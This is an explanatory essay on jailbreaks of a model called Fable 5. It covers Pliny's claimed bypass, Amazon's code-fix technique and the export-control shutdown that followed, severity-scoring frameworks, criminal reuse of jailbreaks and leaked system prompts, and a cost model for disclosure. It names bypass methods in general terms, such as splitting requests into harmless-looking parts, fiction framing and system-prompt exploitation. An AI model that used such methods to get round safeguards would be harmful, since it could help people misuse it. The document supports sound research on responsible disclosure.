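Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within two days Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots to support the claim and said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The methods included altered text characters and fictional settings, but Infobae reports that, by Pliny's account, breaking requests into harmless-looking parts worked better than either.

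Anthropic disputed the claim, telling SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available to the public. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

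The answers from another model may have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Pliny also listed a modified version of Opus 4.8 among the methods. Either could have put text from Opus into the screenshots. The public evidence doesn't establish a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it doesn't fully settle the matter either, because an outsider can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote an answer, and Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product.

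Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic doesn't count that as a security failure. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards, it says it doesn't try to prevent people from extracting system prompts and publishes them itself.

On 24 July 2026, Pliny decided to withhold a supposedly universal technique. This avoided the main danger of publishing, but it left outsiders unable to check the claim. The FAR.AI results, published five days later, covered only public techniques, so they could not confirm or refute the claim.

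### How a request to fix code took Fable 5 offline

Amazon's researchers used a far plainer prompt to get around Fable 5's safeguards, with much larger consequences. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about the method. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

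The next day, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

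The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

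According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks considered any way around Fable 5's guardrails serious because they separated the public from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

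In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor, already known, and ones other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, said Fable 5 was "working as intended" when it agreed to fix the insecure code after declining to review it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's reaction was far out of proportion to the report's contents. Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

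Later tests support much of what Anthropic and Moussouris said about the danger. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models.

The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. Anthropic says researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. If Moussouris is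 right, programmers now have a somewhat less useful model because Anthropic had to block something that weaker models do freely.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Much of this dispute comes from people using "jailbreak" to mean different things. When it restored access, Anthropic defined a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon had found one by that definition, but Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported so far as minor because they only unlocked requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which it blocks as a precaution. Less than three weeks earlier, in its reply to Pliny, it had said that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Amazon's finding would not meet that stricter definition, and Pliny's did not either.

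Anthropic's own rules give Moussouris's view some support, since they list fixing simple flaws in code among the uses that the company's classifiers should allow. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so a person who asks for the fix learns much of what a security review would have revealed. If Anthropic meant to allow such fixes, it is hard to say that it meant the model to refuse to reveal the same flaws.

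The word "universal" is also used in different ways. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) uses it for jailbreaks that work on many requests, even in unrelated fields. In its statement on the export order, Anthropic used it for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A method could meet Anthropic's standard and still be useless for questions about chemistry.

The government doesn't seem to have based its decision on how broad the jailbreak was. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, reported in July that Washington had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in it within hours. The public got access to a model with universal jailbreaks only weeks after losing access to another over a narrow technique. In June, an official had told Axios that other models were not national security threats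 because none surpassed Mythos. Officials may have treated the models differently because they cared more about what a model could do than about how many requests a jailbreak unlocked.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework of November 2026 separates these considerations into four scores. Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest values of each score mean.

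| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model with no safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
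| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to produce a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for that rating. Without a floor, a devastating jailbreak that only experts could find and use might rank below a trivial one that everybody knows. The ceiling keeps a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new from ranking high just because it is well known. A score of 0 means that the developer's ordinary policies can deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it.

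Suppose a security researcher privately finds a jailbreak that takes some skill to use and makes a model considerably better than existing tools at breaking into one family of programs. The table uses invented numbers to show how the jailbreak's scores might change if the researcher posted it, if someone then built it into a simple tool, and if a free model could later do the same work.

| Stage | Capability gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
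|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Private | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Posted online | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Built into a tool | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Matched by a free model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Posting the jailbreak raises the sum from 4 to 7, although the prompt and the model haven't changed. In the last row the sum is also 7, but the capability score of 0 should keep the final rating low, which reflects the argument that publication matters little. The framework can therefore represent the main objection to publishing and one reply to it, but it doesn't score the benefits, such as a faster fix or a better-informed public.

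Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July, and its example shows how much a jailbreak's score depends on what existing tools can already do. In the example, a hypothetical jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a real software flaw. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

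Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. Sacks might object that the tests measured only what Amazon asked for, and that a way around the guardrails could have led to something worse. A shared framework wouldn't end that disagreement, but it would show that it was about capability gain rather than the meaning of "jailbreak". The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

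### Criminal reuse

Criminals learn jailbreaks from each other. On 31 March 2026, someone using the name Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about getting past the safety filters of Claude Opus. By 21 June, Trim was marketing an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, with the jailbreaks built in. Infosecurity Magazine describes the case, based on research by Cato Networks, a security company.

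Buyers of the tool could use the jailbreaks without understanding them or even knowing they were there. According to the advertisement, the tool would produce a finished report on a target website in under ten minutes. In the Forum framework's terms, Trim had taken less than three months to make the jailbreaks much easier to deploy.

It is less clear how much harm this did. The tool also contained 14 conventional scanning programs, so the jailbroken model may account for only part of its usefulness. Trim had a product to sell, which is a reason to doubt the claim that one of the jailbreaks worked 90% of the time. An advertisement is also not evidence that anyone used the tool in an attack.

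The case is also weak evidence against publication by researchers and hobbyists, because a criminal wrote the tutorial for a criminal audience. But Trim said a prompt in the product derived from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, only 12 days after the model's release. Pliny had posted a supposed copy that month, which may have been the source. Cato argued that knowing the exact wording of a system prompt lets an attacker work around each clause instead of guessing. If so, Anthropic gives attackers the same advantage when it publishes its system prompts.

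Trim's tutorial also recommended other models if Claude kept refusing. This supports the view that a determined person will switch models, but it also suggests that Claude was worth trying first.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. These reports are a reason to take jailbreaks seriously, but they don't establish whether the groups relied on published prompts or would have managed without them.

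### What would measure the effect

Counting how many criminals use published jailbreaks would not be enough, because some would have found another way and some jailbreaks would have stayed open for longer if nobody had posted them. A simple comparison of the extra harm from publishing a jailbreak, rather than reporting it privately, is

$$H = (N_{\text{public}}\,T_{\text{public}} - N_{\text{private}}\,T_{\text{private}})\,h.$$

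Here $N$ is the number of misuses per day, $T$ is the number of days until the developer fixes the problem, and $h$ is the average harm each misuse adds beyond what the person could have done with other tools. If $H$ is negative, publishing was better.

Suppose a published jailbreak is misused 50 times a day and the developer fixes it in two days, for a total of 100 misuses. If the finder had reported it privately, perhaps one person a day would have discovered it independently and misused it. Publishing would then cause 70 more misuses than a private report that the developer acted on in 30 days, but 100 fewer than one the developer ignored for 200 days. If an unrestricted model gives equally good help, the choice matters little because each misuse adds almost no harm.

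Whether publishing helps or harms may therefore depend more on how quickly companies act on private reports than on the jailbreak itself. The formula leaves out some slower effects. Other developers can learn from a published technique what to defend against, and attackers can learn how to write the next prompt.

Computer security has a compromise meant to keep both $N$ and $T$ low. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, and the finder may then publish. A centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States has coordinated such reports since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would alert every affected developer at once. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 goes partway towards this. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected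 companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. The programme doesn't pay for reports or cover biological or chemical weapons.

Developers already have some of the data needed to estimate $N$. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It could count the accounts that used a wrapper to get harmful answers before and after someone posted it, but it would not know what those people did with the answers. A clearinghouse could help estimate $T$ by publishing how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks of similar severity, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose. Researchers could estimate $h$ by giving the same tasks to a jailbroken model and to the best unrestricted one, much as Anthropic did with Amazon's examples.

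Comparing past cases could mislead, because people may be more likely to publish harmless jailbreaks and report dangerous ones privately. For jailbreaks with low severity scores, a clearinghouse could avoid this problem by randomly choosing how long each finder must wait before publishing. If shorter waits led to faster repairs without much extra misuse, that would be good evidence for publishing such jailbreaks early. Running the same experiment with a jailbreak that helped people make weapons would be reckless.
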